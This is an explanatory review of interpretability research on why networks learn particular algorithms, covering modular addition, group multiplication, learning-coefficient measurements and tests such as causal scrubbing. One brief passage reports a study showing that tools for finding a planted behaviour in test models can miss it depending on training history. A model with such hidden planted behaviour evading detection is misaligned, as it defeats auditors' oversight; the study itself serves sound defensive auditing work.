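An early Claude model answered English prompts in Russian. A full account of the model would have shown how it produced Russian, but not why it had learned to do so. Some researchers think the training process is the main thing to explain.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, complain that interpretability researchers usually ask why a model did something on a given input, and rarely why it developed the behaviour. An answer to the second question could apply to any model that the same process produces. One of their examples is the class-selective neuron, which fires for a single category of output. These neurons looked like ideal units for interpretation until studies found that they harm a network's performance and, later, that they are left over from early training. Someone who examined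 only the finished network could easily have assumed that these neurons helped it work.

### Why training on modular addition produces waves

Nanda and colleagues found that their network adds by rotating points around circles, but they did not explain why training favoured that method over others. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, describe a network that does the same task as a plain lookup table. Its neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU, and it relies on the identity

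¼(*x* + *y*)² − ¼(*x* − *y*)² = *xy*

The network has two neurons for each pair of numbers, one for each square. For a given pair, *x* is 1 if the first input matches the pair's first number and 0 otherwise, and *y* does the same for the second. The product *xy* is 1 only when the inputs are that pair, and the output weights add 1 to the score of the answer stored for it. For addition modulo 71, the network takes 10,082 neurons and is always right, without using waves.

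Morwani and colleagues explain the preference for waves in terms of the margin. For one input, the margin is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit of any wrong answer. A network's margin is the smallest margin over all inputs, after scaling its weights to a standard size. A network that already answers everything correctly can still lower its loss by enlarging its weights, which increases the margin on every input. A penalty on large weights counteracts this, so the best network has the largest margin for weights of a given size. An earlier theorem shows that this holds exactly in the limit as the penalty approaches zero.

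To find the network with the largest margin, they first looked for the best single neuron. Each neuron has one list of weights for the first number, one for the second and one for the answer. Averaged over all inputs, its contribution to the margin is proportional to

sum over frequencies of (strength in list 1 × strength in list 2 × strength in list 3)

Because the strengths multiply, a neuron with a fixed total of squared weights contributes most when it uses a single frequency. With strength 1 at one frequency in all three lists, it contributes 1. If it divides the same total equally between two frequencies, each strength falls to about 0.71 and the two products add up to only 0.71.

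The network as a whole should use every frequency. Modulo 71 there are 35, and their cosines sum to 35 for the right answer and to −0.5 for every wrong one, so no wrong answer scores close to the right one. By the theorem's formula, the best network's margin is about six times the lookup table's for the same amount of weight.

Morwani and colleagues then trained networks with 500 neurons on addition modulo 71. In the squaring networks, almost all of each neuron's weight was at one frequency, all 35 frequencies appeared about equally often, and the margin approached the calculated maximum. In ReLU networks with an ordinary weight penalty, about 90 per cent of the power in a typical neuron's input weights was at one frequency. The theorem also requires the shifts of a neuron's two input waves to add up to the shift of its output wave. Yip and colleagues later found this relation in their ReLU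 networks.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the proof to sums of *k* numbers modulo *p*, for networks with at least 2²ᵏ⁻² × (*p* − 1) neurons. For four numbers modulo 47, the minimum is 2,944 neurons. A network of this size used all 23 frequencies, and each neuron used one. They also found pairs of overlapping cosine waves in the attention weights of one-layer transformers, although the proof doesn't cover transformers.

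These are good predictions, but the networks in the proofs are much simpler than a transformer. They have one hidden layer, no attention, an activation that squares its input (or raises it to the power *k*) and an unusual weight penalty, and they train on every possible input. Nanda and colleagues' transformers trained on a fraction of the pairs and used only a handful of the 56 frequencies available modulo 113, but they would use all 56 if the theorem applied to them. The theorem therefore gives a good reason for neurons to specialise in waves but doesn't predict which frequencies a transformer will use, or how many.

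It also describes the best possible network, not the path training takes, so it can't explain why the general method overtakes memorisation so late. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) follows that path, again for a two-layer network of squaring neurons. According to its theory, training moves from one plateau to the next, and the network learns a new wave each time.

### The local learning coefficient

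Few tasks are simple enough for a proof of this kind. Researchers in developmental interpretability instead look for stages in training by measuring the loss at weights close to the network's current ones. This research programme builds on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights give the same behaviour.

Suppose a network has two weights, *u* and *v*, and its loss is *u*² + *v*². The settings with a loss below some small number ε form a disc whose area is proportional to ε. If the loss is (*u* + *v*)² instead, raising *u* and lowering *v* by the same amount doesn't change the loss. The low-loss settings near the minimum then form a strip whose area is proportional to √ε. The local learning coefficient is the power of ε in these areas, 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. When the coefficient is low, the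 weights can change in many ways without making the network worse, and in this sense the solution is simple.

Bayesian inference favours such solutions. If two of them fit 1,000 training examples equally well and their coefficients differ by 1, the simpler one is roughly 1,000 times as probable. Networks don't train by Bayesian inference, though, so the theory is only a guide to what training will do.

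Researchers can't measure these volumes directly in a network with millions of weights. They start from the trained weights and take many small random steps, with one pull towards low loss and another back towards the starting point. The estimate is

*nβ* × (average loss along the way − loss at the start)

where *n* is the number of examples and *β* sets the strength of the pull towards low loss. If *nβ* is 500 and the loss rises by 0.02 on average, the coefficient is about 10. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) adapts the method to single parts of a network.

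Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the coefficient in a small language model with two layers of attention and about 3 million weights. They divided training into stages wherever the curve briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the model that matched:

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token usually follows the current one |
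| 900–6,500 | It learned common phrases and began to use word order |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some heads began to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed |

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in a text, the head raises the logit of "Potter" after the next "Harry". It relies on the previous-token heads, which record at each position which token came before. So the last two stages in the table correspond to two steps in building one circuit, and the researchers found the boundary between them without looking for that circuit.

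The match is less impressive than a correct forecast would have been, because they chose what to measure after seeing the stages. They found no significant change in the fifth and final stage. They also couldn't explain why the coefficient fell during the third stage, when the model was apparently acquiring something new. Other training runs divided into similar stages.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) measured the coefficient for networks learning addition modulo 53, averaging over 100 training runs. It rose to a peak while the networks were still failing on pairs of numbers they hadn't trained on, then fell as their accuracy on those pairs improved. The calculation used only the training pairs and, unlike Nanda and colleagues' progress measures, didn't require knowing the algorithm.

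The theory behind the fall is less convincing. It needs the general solution to have a lower coefficient than the memorised one, but for this 1,024-neuron network, Cullen and colleagues' formulas give at most about 81,000 for the general solution and 27,000 for the memorised one. The two figures are hardly comparable, because the formula for the memorised solution treats the input weights as fixed. Cullen and colleagues also warn that real networks may have lower coefficients than the formula for the general solution gives.

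### A test in a larger language model

If the coefficient reflects how a mechanism develops, the parts of a model that matter most for a task should also have the least freedom in their weights. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested this in Pythia-1B, a language model with 154 public checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). They first used interventions alone to identify a circuit of 26 attention heads and MLP layers that helps the model close nested brackets. Then they measured how sensitive the model's predictions were to small changes in the weights of each of its 144 heads and MLP layers.

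When this sensitivity changed between checkpoints, the effect of ablating the same component tended to change too, with a median rank correlation of 0.51 (1 is perfect agreement). But the median correlation was almost as high, at 0.50, between each component's sensitivity and the typical ablation effect across the whole model. Most of the agreement therefore reflects a trend that the components share, so this measure is little help in identifying which of them is acquiring a role.

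Estimates of the coefficient itself ranked the finished model's components in roughly the same order as ablation, with a correlation of 0.64. On natural text containing brackets, where nobody had identified a circuit, the correlation fell to 0.16. Ji and colleagues also found that the standard estimation method moved each weight by several times its typical size, which was enough to change the model's predictions. A tighter restriction preserved the predictions but made the estimate almost uninformative about the loss. They avoided the problem by allowing only small changes, but the problem casts doubt on earlier estimates for models this large.

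### What theory and interpretability could give each other

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* proposes a division of labour like that between physics and biology. A mathematical theory of training, which it calls learning mechanics, would predict broad quantities such as loss but couldn't by itself explain what a feature means. Interpretability researchers study meaning but rely on assumptions they seldom derive, such as that features are directions, or that a circuit occupies only part of a network. The theory could show when training produces such structure. For instance, if training turned out to minimise a definite kind of complexity, researchers could ask whether sparse features minimise it.

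Interpretability in turn gives theorists something specific to explain. The best example is modular addition, where Morwani and colleagues set out to explain a pattern that Nanda and colleagues had found by studying weights. This case is also unusually easy, because both groups could write the mechanism as a formula.

Biderman and colleagues would judge progress by three abilities, each harder than the last: predicting a property of a model before training ends, adjusting training while it is under way, and designing a procedure that reliably produces the property. Developers can already predict loss fairly well from a model's size and the amount of computation used to train it, but their predictions of other properties are less consistent. They can forecast what a model will memorise better from partly trained copies of it than from smaller models that have finished training. But without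 training a large model, nobody can reliably say which passages it will memorise.

Designing a model's behavior through training is further off. Suppose a developer wants the share of women in an image generator's pictures of a profession to match their share of the people who work in it. Using training pictures with the same share isn't enough, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that produces the match.

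Changing the course of training can also test an explanation. In one experiment, researchers noticed that a language model suddenly developed internal structure for syntax shortly before its grammar improved. By changing when the structure appeared, they confirmed that it caused the improvement. Ablating the structure after training would have shown only that the finished model depends on it.

### Objections

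The most obvious objection is that the proofs cover networks nobody would use. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* replies that partial theories already help with large models. One such theory shows how to scale a network so that the best learning rate, which sets the size of each update, stays nearly the same as the network gets wider. Developers can then find the rate on a small model and use it on a large one. This is a success in training models efficiently, but the theory does not predict which mechanisms a model will learn.

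Outsiders also lack the evidence, because most developers of commercial models don't publish their checkpoints or training data. Independent researchers therefore depend on open models like Pythia. Anthropic could trace Claude's Russian answers to training examples because it could search its own training data, whereas an outside auditor could only have examined the activations.

A harder problem is that knowing the cause of a behaviour may do little to help predict what the model will do now. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines language models that, for a period during training, do worse than chance on a task with repeated names. In that period, copying the repeated name already hurts performance, and the mechanism that later suppresses the copying is still weak. Giving an early model the weights of the mature suppressing components moved its behaviour part of the way towards the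 mature model's. Much of this history is not visible in the finished model, but someone who knew only the early mechanism would badly mispredict how the finished model behaves.

Even a complete training history would not be enough to explain how a model works, since someone could repeat AlphaZero's whole training run and still not know how it chooses a move. Someone deciding whether to release a model therefore has to examine the model itself.

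A model's training history can affect what interpretability tools find in it. *The Model Organism Lottery (2026)* compares models trained by different methods to show the same odd behaviour. Interpretability tools worked better on some of these models than on others, even when only the source of the training data differed. A tool that finds a planted behaviour in one test model may therefore miss the same behaviour in a model with a different training history.

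## Whether networks trained on one task learn one algorithm

Nanda and colleagues' explanation of modular addition came mainly from one network, and another network may add differently. Olah and colleagues' claim of universality is easiest to test in small algorithmic models, because researchers can compare the whole algorithms those models learn. They have done so for addition and for permutations, and in both cases a later team disagreed with the first about what the networks were doing.

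### The Pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Model B had ordinary attention, like Nanda's network. In Model A, they fixed the attention so that every position always got the same weight. Both models placed the numbers on circles. The Clock algorithm then adds two angles by multiplying sines and cosines. Ordinary attention can help with the multiplying, but constant attention can't because it can only add.

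Model A averages the two points instead. At a frequency with angle *w* per step, the midpoint between the points for *a* and *b* is

cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) × ( cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2) )

On a twelve-hour clock with the hours 30 degrees apart, 1 sits at 30 degrees and 3 at 90. Their midpoint lies at 60 degrees, 0.87 of the way from the centre to the edge. The numbers 6 and 10 also add up to 4 modulo 12, and their midpoint lies at 240 degrees, halfway to the edge. The two midpoints are on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides of the centre. Doubling either angle gives 120 degrees (after removing a full turn from 480), the position of 4. For any sum, all the pairs that give it have their midpoints on one such line, and the points closer to that line than to any other sum's line form two opposite slices of a pizza.

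The MLP can double the angle with absolute values, which a pair of ReLU neurons can supply because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). For any angle *t*,

|cos *t*| − |sin *t*| ≈ cos 2*t*

and the error is never more than 0.17. Taking the absolute value of the midpoint's first coordinate and subtracting that of its second therefore gives roughly |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)). The same step with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. The output weights compare the result with each candidate *c*, as in the Clock algorithm, so that

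logit for *c* ≈ |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

The second factor is the Clock's logit. The first factor is the same for every candidate answer, so the right answer still has the highest score, but all the scores shrink as *a* and *b* move apart on the circle. When *a* and *b* are exactly opposite, every score is zero. On the twelve-hour clock, 1 + 7, 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 have different answers (8, 10 and 12) but the same midpoint, the centre of the circle, so no later step can recover the answer from the midpoint. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs give a signal so weak that small errors can change the answer.

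Other frequencies make up for this, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in Model A's embedding, the model got 32.8 per cent of the pairs right. With three circles it got most of them right (they report 91.4 per cent in one place and 99.7 in another). They also found three helper circles at twice the frequency of the main ones. On the doubled clock, 1 and 7 both land on 60 degrees, so their midpoint is on the edge and the signal is as strong as possible. It points directly away from 8 on the original clock, so the network only has to reverse the sign. The helper circles alone gave only 16.7 per cent accuracy, but all six circles together gave 100 per cent.

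### How different the two networks are

The best evidence for the new algorithm comes from Model A's logits when computed from one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variance in these logits, while the Clock formula explained about 75.4 per cent.

Zhong and colleagues also defined two measures that they could compute automatically for many networks. *Distance irrelevance* divides the typical spread of the correct logits among pairs with the same *a* − *b* by their spread over all pairs. It should be low for a Pizza network, where the difference largely determines the logit. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. *Gradient symmetry* compares how a logit responds to the same small change in *a*'s embedding and in *b*'s. Raising either term of a sum has the same effect, whereas the effect of raising *x* in a product *xy* depends on *y*. Model A scored 99.4 per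 cent and Model B 33.4 per cent. Model A's score is less informative than it looks, because in any network that starts by adding the two embeddings, changing either one has almost the same effect.

"The Clock and the Pizza" also reports on networks trained with different mixtures of constant and ordinary attention. Networks with little ordinary attention used the Pizza algorithm, and those with a lot used the Clock, with a fairly sharp change in between. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention before they switched. The paper suggests this is because extra width makes the linear layers more capable, while an attention head still supplies just one number per position. Some networks seemed to be hybrids, perhaps using the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

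These results cover only the networks that passed a test for circular embeddings, which were 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The test was strict, so some of the networks that failed may have had nearly circular embeddings, but others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves that nobody analysed.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that Clock and Pizza networks differ in the way Zhong's team thought. They examined all the neurons of one frequency together. Before the ReLU, each neuron's input is roughly

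cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + φ′)

with its own shifts φ and φ′. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron, the inputs to the whole group depend on only two numbers, cos *wa* + cos *wb* and sin *wa* + sin *wb*. Those are the coordinates of the Pizza midpoint, multiplied by two, and over all pairs they fill a disc. The Clock would produce a circle. The team downloaded Zhong's own trained models and found the disc in both, with two dimensions explaining more than 99 per cent of the variance. In hundreds of further networks, neurons fired most strongly when *a* and *b* were close together on the circle, with either kind of attention. Networks that received the two embeddings side by side, rather than added together, had a clearly different four-dimensional pattern, so the method can detect a difference where there is one. The team concludes that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise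 in practice.

That is convincing about the neurons' inputs, but the outputs still differ. With only one circle left, Model A's accuracy falls to zero at certain values of *a* − *b*, while Model B's doesn't depend on *a* − *b*. Networks can therefore share a first step and still process its result differently. Whether a network counts as a Clock or a Pizza may also depend on how much of it one examines. In Yip and colleagues' constant-attention networks, the Clock formula fitted the final logits better than the Pizza formula. Nanda's evidence that attention heads multiply came from a network trained on far fewer of the pairs, with much stronger weight decay, so the claim that the Clock never occurs may not extend to it.

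### Groups, representations and cosets

Numbers under modular addition form a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third. In a group, one element changes nothing, every element has an inverse that undoes it, and the bracketing of a long combination makes no difference. The shuffles of five cards form another group, *S*₅, with 120 elements. The order of shuffles matters, because swapping the first two of the cards ABC and then the last two gives BCA, but doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB.

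A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. For modular addition, the matrix for *a* can be a rotation by *wa*, since rotating by *wa* and then by *wb* is the same as rotating by *w*(*a*+*b*). For shuffles of five cards, one representation is the sign, a single number that is 1 if the shuffle is made of an even number of swaps and −1 if the number is odd. Another moves five coordinates the way the shuffle moves the cards. This never changes the sum of the coordinates, and leaving the sum out gives the four-dimensional "standard" representation. A representation is irreducible if it can't be split into smaller ones.

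Cosets come from a smaller group inside the larger one. In *S*₅, the 24 shuffles that leave the card in place 5 where it is form a smaller group. Following each with a swap of places 1 and 5 gives a coset, the 24 shuffles that move the card from place 5 to place 1. Modulo 6, the numbers 0 and 3 form a smaller group with cosets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}.

### Matrices or cosets

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed one algorithm for every finite group:

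1. The embeddings turn the inputs *a* and *b* into their matrices.
2. The MLP multiplies the matrices, which gives the matrix of the product *ab*.
3. The output weights multiply this by the matrix that undoes each candidate *c*, and the logit is the trace of the result (the sum of its diagonal entries).

The trace is largest for the identity matrix, which appears when *c* = *ab*. A rotation by θ has trace 2 cos θ, so the Clock's formula for modular addition is a special case. In the standard representation of *S*₅, the trace is the number of cards left in place minus 1, so it is 4 when no card moves and 2 when two cards are swapped.

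They tested this on a network with 128 neurons that had learned *S*₅. The traces of two representations, sign and standard, explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in its logits. The embeddings used 17 of 120 possible directions, which is the number those two representations require. Removing the standard representation of *ab* from the neurons raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the parts that depended on one input alone made no difference. The team spelled out how ReLU neurons could do the multiplication for one-dimensional representations, but not for higher-dimensional ones.

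Chughtai and colleagues then trained networks of two designs on seven groups, with four random starts for each. All the networks seemed to use the algorithm, but with different representations. Of 50 networks trained on *S*₅, most learned the sign and standard representations, some learned others, and the number learned varied. The researchers described this as weak universality, in which networks share a family of possible circuits, and rejected strong universality, in which every network learns the same circuits. They were puzzled that networks learned the standard representation much more often than its product with the sign representation, which has the same dimension and performs better for the same total weight.

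Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up for *S*₅ and *S*₆ and reached a different conclusion. Their simplest example is a neuron that helps find the sign of the product. It receives 1 from the left input if that shuffle is even and −1 if it is odd, and the reverse from the right input. A second neuron with all signs flipped covers the case the first one misses.

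| Left | Right | Total input | Neuron | Flipped neuron | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | 0 | even |
| odd | odd | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 | 0 | even |
| even | odd | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | 0 | odd |
| odd | even | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 | 2 | odd |

If either neuron fires, the product is odd. If both are silent, it is even.

Other neurons respond to the movement of individual cards. Suppose a neuron responds to whether the card in place 5 moves to place 1. The right input, which is applied first, moves the card in place 5 to some place *k*. The left input moves the card in some place *m* to place 1. The card that started in place 5 therefore reaches place 1 only if *k* = *m*. In Stander and colleagues' example, the neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for *k* = 1 to 5, and 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for *m* = 1 to 5. The total is 2(*k* − *m*), which is zero exactly when the card reaches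 place 1, so if the neuron fires, that move did not happen. There are 25 such moves, and knowing which of them happen is enough to identify the shuffle.

This account uses no matrices, but it predicts most of what the earlier team had measured. If the product *ab* and a candidate *c* send three of the five cards to the same places, then combining *ab* with the inverse of *c* leaves three cards where they were, and its trace in the standard representation is 2. Counting the cards on which *ab* and *c* agree therefore gives the same logits as the traces, apart from a constant. Quantities that depend on a coset also tend to concentrate in a few representations, so removing those representations ruins a coset network's performance too. The first team's logit and ablation results therefore couldn't be used to distinguish between the two accounts.

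Stander and colleagues looked for the matrices and found only the sign representation. They also found evidence that only cosets seemed to explain. In more than 99 per cent of the neurons in 228 networks, the neuron's input varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than it did overall, and in most neurons it was practically constant within each coset. When the team replaced every ReLU with an absolute value, so that one neuron could do the work of two, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent and the loss fell. This would be surprising if the networks used the ReLUs to multiply matrices.

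### A fuller account with a guarantee

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argued that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not shown how the neurons work together. They noticed that a representation can act by permuting a small set of vectors. For shuffles of four cards, the vectors can point to the corners of a tetrahedron, and each shuffle rearranges the corners by turning or reflecting the tetrahedron. For five cards, the vectors can point to five evenly spaced corners in four dimensions.

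In their account, each neuron handles one pair of corners, and together the neurons measure the corners' positions along a single shared direction. The readings of 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the card example are such measurements. A neuron's value depends only on where one corner goes, so it is constant on cosets. It also lies within one representation. Any quantity with both properties must have the form that Wu and colleagues describe.

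The circuit works because of the shared direction. When a neuron fires, it lowers the logit of every candidate that makes that neuron's move, relative to the other candidates. The right answer makes five moves, and none of the neurons for those moves fires. For a wrong answer, the five totals 2(*k* − *m*) add up to zero, because *k* and *m* each run through all five places. They can't all be zero, so at least one is positive, and its neuron fires and lowers that candidate's logit. This argument fails if the readings differ from neuron to neuron or if some of the 25 neurons are missing, and the coset account had not ruled out either possibility.

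It also explains the preference for the standard representation. A full circuit for that representation needs 5² = 25 neurons, while the version multiplied by the sign has at least 10 corners and so needs at least 10² = 100.

The team compared the accounts by turning them into compact proofs of the networks' accuracy. The corner account implies that an idealised network treats all 14,400 pairs of shuffles alike, so one run is enough to check it. The rest of the proof bounds how far the real network can differ from the ideal one. Across 100 networks trained on *S*₅, checking the proof took an average of 0.75 seconds, against 2.20 for running every pair. It guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks, while the proofs based on cosets gave no guarantee for any of them.

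The corner account also guaranteed nothing for about half the networks. Many of these broke its conditions because their readings weren't shared or pairs of corners were missing. So the dispute has a verified answer for roughly half the networks and an incomplete one for the rest. The coset account's bound of zero is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because Wu and colleagues had to choose how to turn an informal explanation into a proof, and a better choice might have given a better bound. But they also repeated the coset team's interventions on a network that the coset account couldn't describe and got similar results, so those interventions weren't strong support for the coset account.

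### One algorithm for addition

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by Gavin McCracken and colleagues, tries to unify the rival accounts of modular addition. It starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows it to 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. Each list is a coset, and the theorem guarantees that such lists share exactly one number when the divisors have no common factor and multiply to the modulus, here 91.

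A prime modulus has no such divisors, so the team defined approximate cosets. At frequency 11 modulo 66, the numbers 0, 6, 12 and so on land on the same point of the circle and form a true coset. At frequency 11 modulo 67, each of these numbers lands 1/67 of a turn from the next. A neuron that responds most strongly to 0 therefore responds almost as strongly to 6 and 61, and a little less to 12 and 55. Each frequency narrows the answer to an approximate coset like this one, and several frequencies together leave one number. Both the Clock and the Pizza fit this description.

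The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues proved that four random frequencies modulo 113 have at least an even chance of separating the right answer from every wrong one by more than a tenth of the top score. For a modulus of 12,769 (113 squared), eight are enough. In trained networks, the number grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. The one exception, which the team can't explain, was networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding. These use every frequency, as the best network should according to Morwani and colleagues' theorem, but adding a learned embedding or a second layer reduces the number to a handful.

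The unity comes partly from how approximate cosets are defined. Any neuron whose input is a wave fires on one stretch of the circle, which counts as an approximate coset. McCracken's team acknowledges that its proof is short because it chose a "very powerful definition". The substantive finding is that neurons carry waves in so many network designs. Across a wide range of training settings, the researchers could replace first-layer neurons with simple waves without lowering accuracy, though later layers of transformers also needed waves in *a* + *b*. Their conjecture that all group tasks lead to coset or approximate coset circuits is less well supported, because it relies on the coset account of permutations, which Wu's team found incomplete.

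### Multiplication as addition

*The Discrete-Log Clock* argues that networks only seemed to multiply modulo a prime in a messier way than they add, using every frequency, because earlier researchers had listed the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 113, every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3, so multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents modulo 112. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, and their product is 3⁵, or 243, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 113. When the numbers are in order of their exponents (their discrete logarithms), the embedding has four strong frequencies, and 496 of the 512 neurons have more than 85 per cent of their energy at a single frequency, compared with none in the ordinary order.

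The mechanism appeared for ten primes, and for about 80 per cent of random starts modulo 113. The study reports no ablations and doesn't test whether the networks use the Clock or the Pizza. The result is also weaker evidence for universality because it would have been surprising if training had led to a different method. A network with a learned embedding treats the numbers only as labels, so multiplying nonzero numbers modulo 113 is the same task as adding modulo 112 with the labels rearranged.

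Multiplication modulo a number that isn't prime is a different kind of task, because some nonzero numbers have no inverse. Modulo 6, nothing times 2 gives 1. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) point out that the numbers still divide into smaller groups according to the factors they share with the modulus. Modulo 6, 2 and 4 form a group in which multiplying by 4 changes nothing, since 4 × 2 = 2 and 4 × 4 = 4. In a network trained to multiply modulo 165, the embeddings followed these divisions, and within each of the larger groups a few frequencies accounted for over 94 per cent of the variance. Chen and colleagues propose that the network first finds the group that contains the answer and then uses waves to choose within it.

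### How abstractly to describe an algorithm

Much of the disagreement is about the level of description. The table lists four descriptions of a network that adds, from most detailed to most abstract, and what each helps to predict.

| Description | Do networks agree? | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The frequencies it uses | No, they change with the random start | Which wrong answers come closest |
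| How it combines the two inputs | Disputed | Which pairs of numbers give a weak signal |
| Narrowing the answer with several waves | Yes, in most networks studied | Roughly how many frequencies it needs |
| Adding modulo *n* | Yes, if it has learned the task | The right answers |

Agreement between networks is easier to find at levels further down the table, but each step down yields fewer predictions. A claim of universality therefore means little without a stated level and a prediction about networks that nobody has examined. Weak universality has the best support, because researchers who know the possible frequencies or representations know what to look for in a new network, though they must still check which ones it uses.

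A more abstract description doesn't resolve every dispute. If an MLP is said to multiply the matrices of a representation and it doesn't, describing it more abstractly would only hide the mistake. The Clock and the Pizza would also fail differently once a network has only one circle left, so the distinction is useful even if both start from the same disc.

Researchers are now trying to predict the details that vary between networks. In the account by He and colleagues, frequencies compete within each neuron, and the winner depends on how strong each frequency is at random initialization and how well its waves line up. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) finds that networks combining a sequence of elements learn the representations in order of importance, whereas Chughtai's team had found no fixed order for pairs. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*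 (2026) extends the theory to any finite group. But according to *Math for AI safety* (2026), researchers still have to train a network to find out which representations it learns.

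## Whether the tests can tell a right explanation from a wrong one

In the dispute over permutation networks, interventions that seemed to confirm the coset account gave similar results on a network that the account couldn't describe. A wrong explanation can therefore pass a test. Researchers have two general tests that are meant to be stricter. Both turn an explanation into precise predictions about the effects of swapping activations between inputs.

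### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests an explanation by making every swap that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right. Suppose a network receives three numbers and must answer yes if either of the first two is above 3. According to the explanation, component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D answers yes if either check succeeds, and C does nothing useful.

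The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation should mean the same thing in both runs. A researcher can therefore run the network on (5, 6, 7) and replace A's activation with its value from (8, 0, 4). C's activation can come from any input. Causal scrubbing makes all the permitted swaps together, choosing the replacements at random and working back from the output. If the explanation is right, the network should perform about as well as before. But if A actually checks whether the first two numbers add up to more than 10, the swap would give the later components false information, because those numbers add up to 11 in one input and 8 in the other. Over many inputs, performance would fall.

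The score is the share of the network's performance that survives. One of Redwood's networks checked whether the brackets in a sequence balance. The team's explanation named three attention heads and what each one checks. Two versions that specified how some of these heads get their information scored 88 and 84 per cent, while a version that specified this for all of them scored 72 per cent. The usual account of induction heads scored only 35 per cent in a two-layer language model. The team raised the score to 86 per cent by revising the account in several ways, such as letting the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one.

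A wrong explanation can score well. If every number above 3 in the data happened to be even and all the others odd, the test couldn't distinguish a component that checks size from one that checks evenness. An explanation can also score higher by leaving out components that work against the right answer, like the negative name movers in GPT-2.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's creators, later wrote that its results had led the team to give up interpretability research. He thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. Another commenter had applied the method to the account of modular addition and found that the account held up quite well.

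### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction also covers swaps that should change the output, and predicts the new output. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. The proposed algorithm adds the first two numbers to get a subtotal, stores the third, and then adds it to the subtotal. For 1, 3 and 5, the subtotal is 4 and the answer is 9. For 4, 5 and 6, the subtotal is 9 and the answer is 15. Copying the second subtotal into the first calculation gives 9 + 5 = 14.

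A researcher then makes the matching change in the network by running it on 1, 3, 5 while overwriting the neuron that supposedly holds the subtotal with its value from the run on 4, 5, 6. An output of 14 supports the explanation. If the neuron actually held the sum of the first and third numbers, the copied value would be 10, and the network would answer 10 + 3 = 13. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

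A variable may be spread over many neurons, so distributed alignment search (DAS) uses training to find one or more directions along which swapping values has the predicted effect. This makes the test far more widely applicable, but part of the explanation then comes from an optimiser that selects directions only for passing the test.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether such criteria ever single out one explanation, a property they call identifiability. They trained networks small enough for a computer to search through the candidate explanations. The first had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true.

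The researchers searched in two ways. In one, they looked for circuits that could do the task without the rest of the network, and then for logical meanings for each circuit's neurons. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. In the other, they started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that matched it under interchange interventions. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

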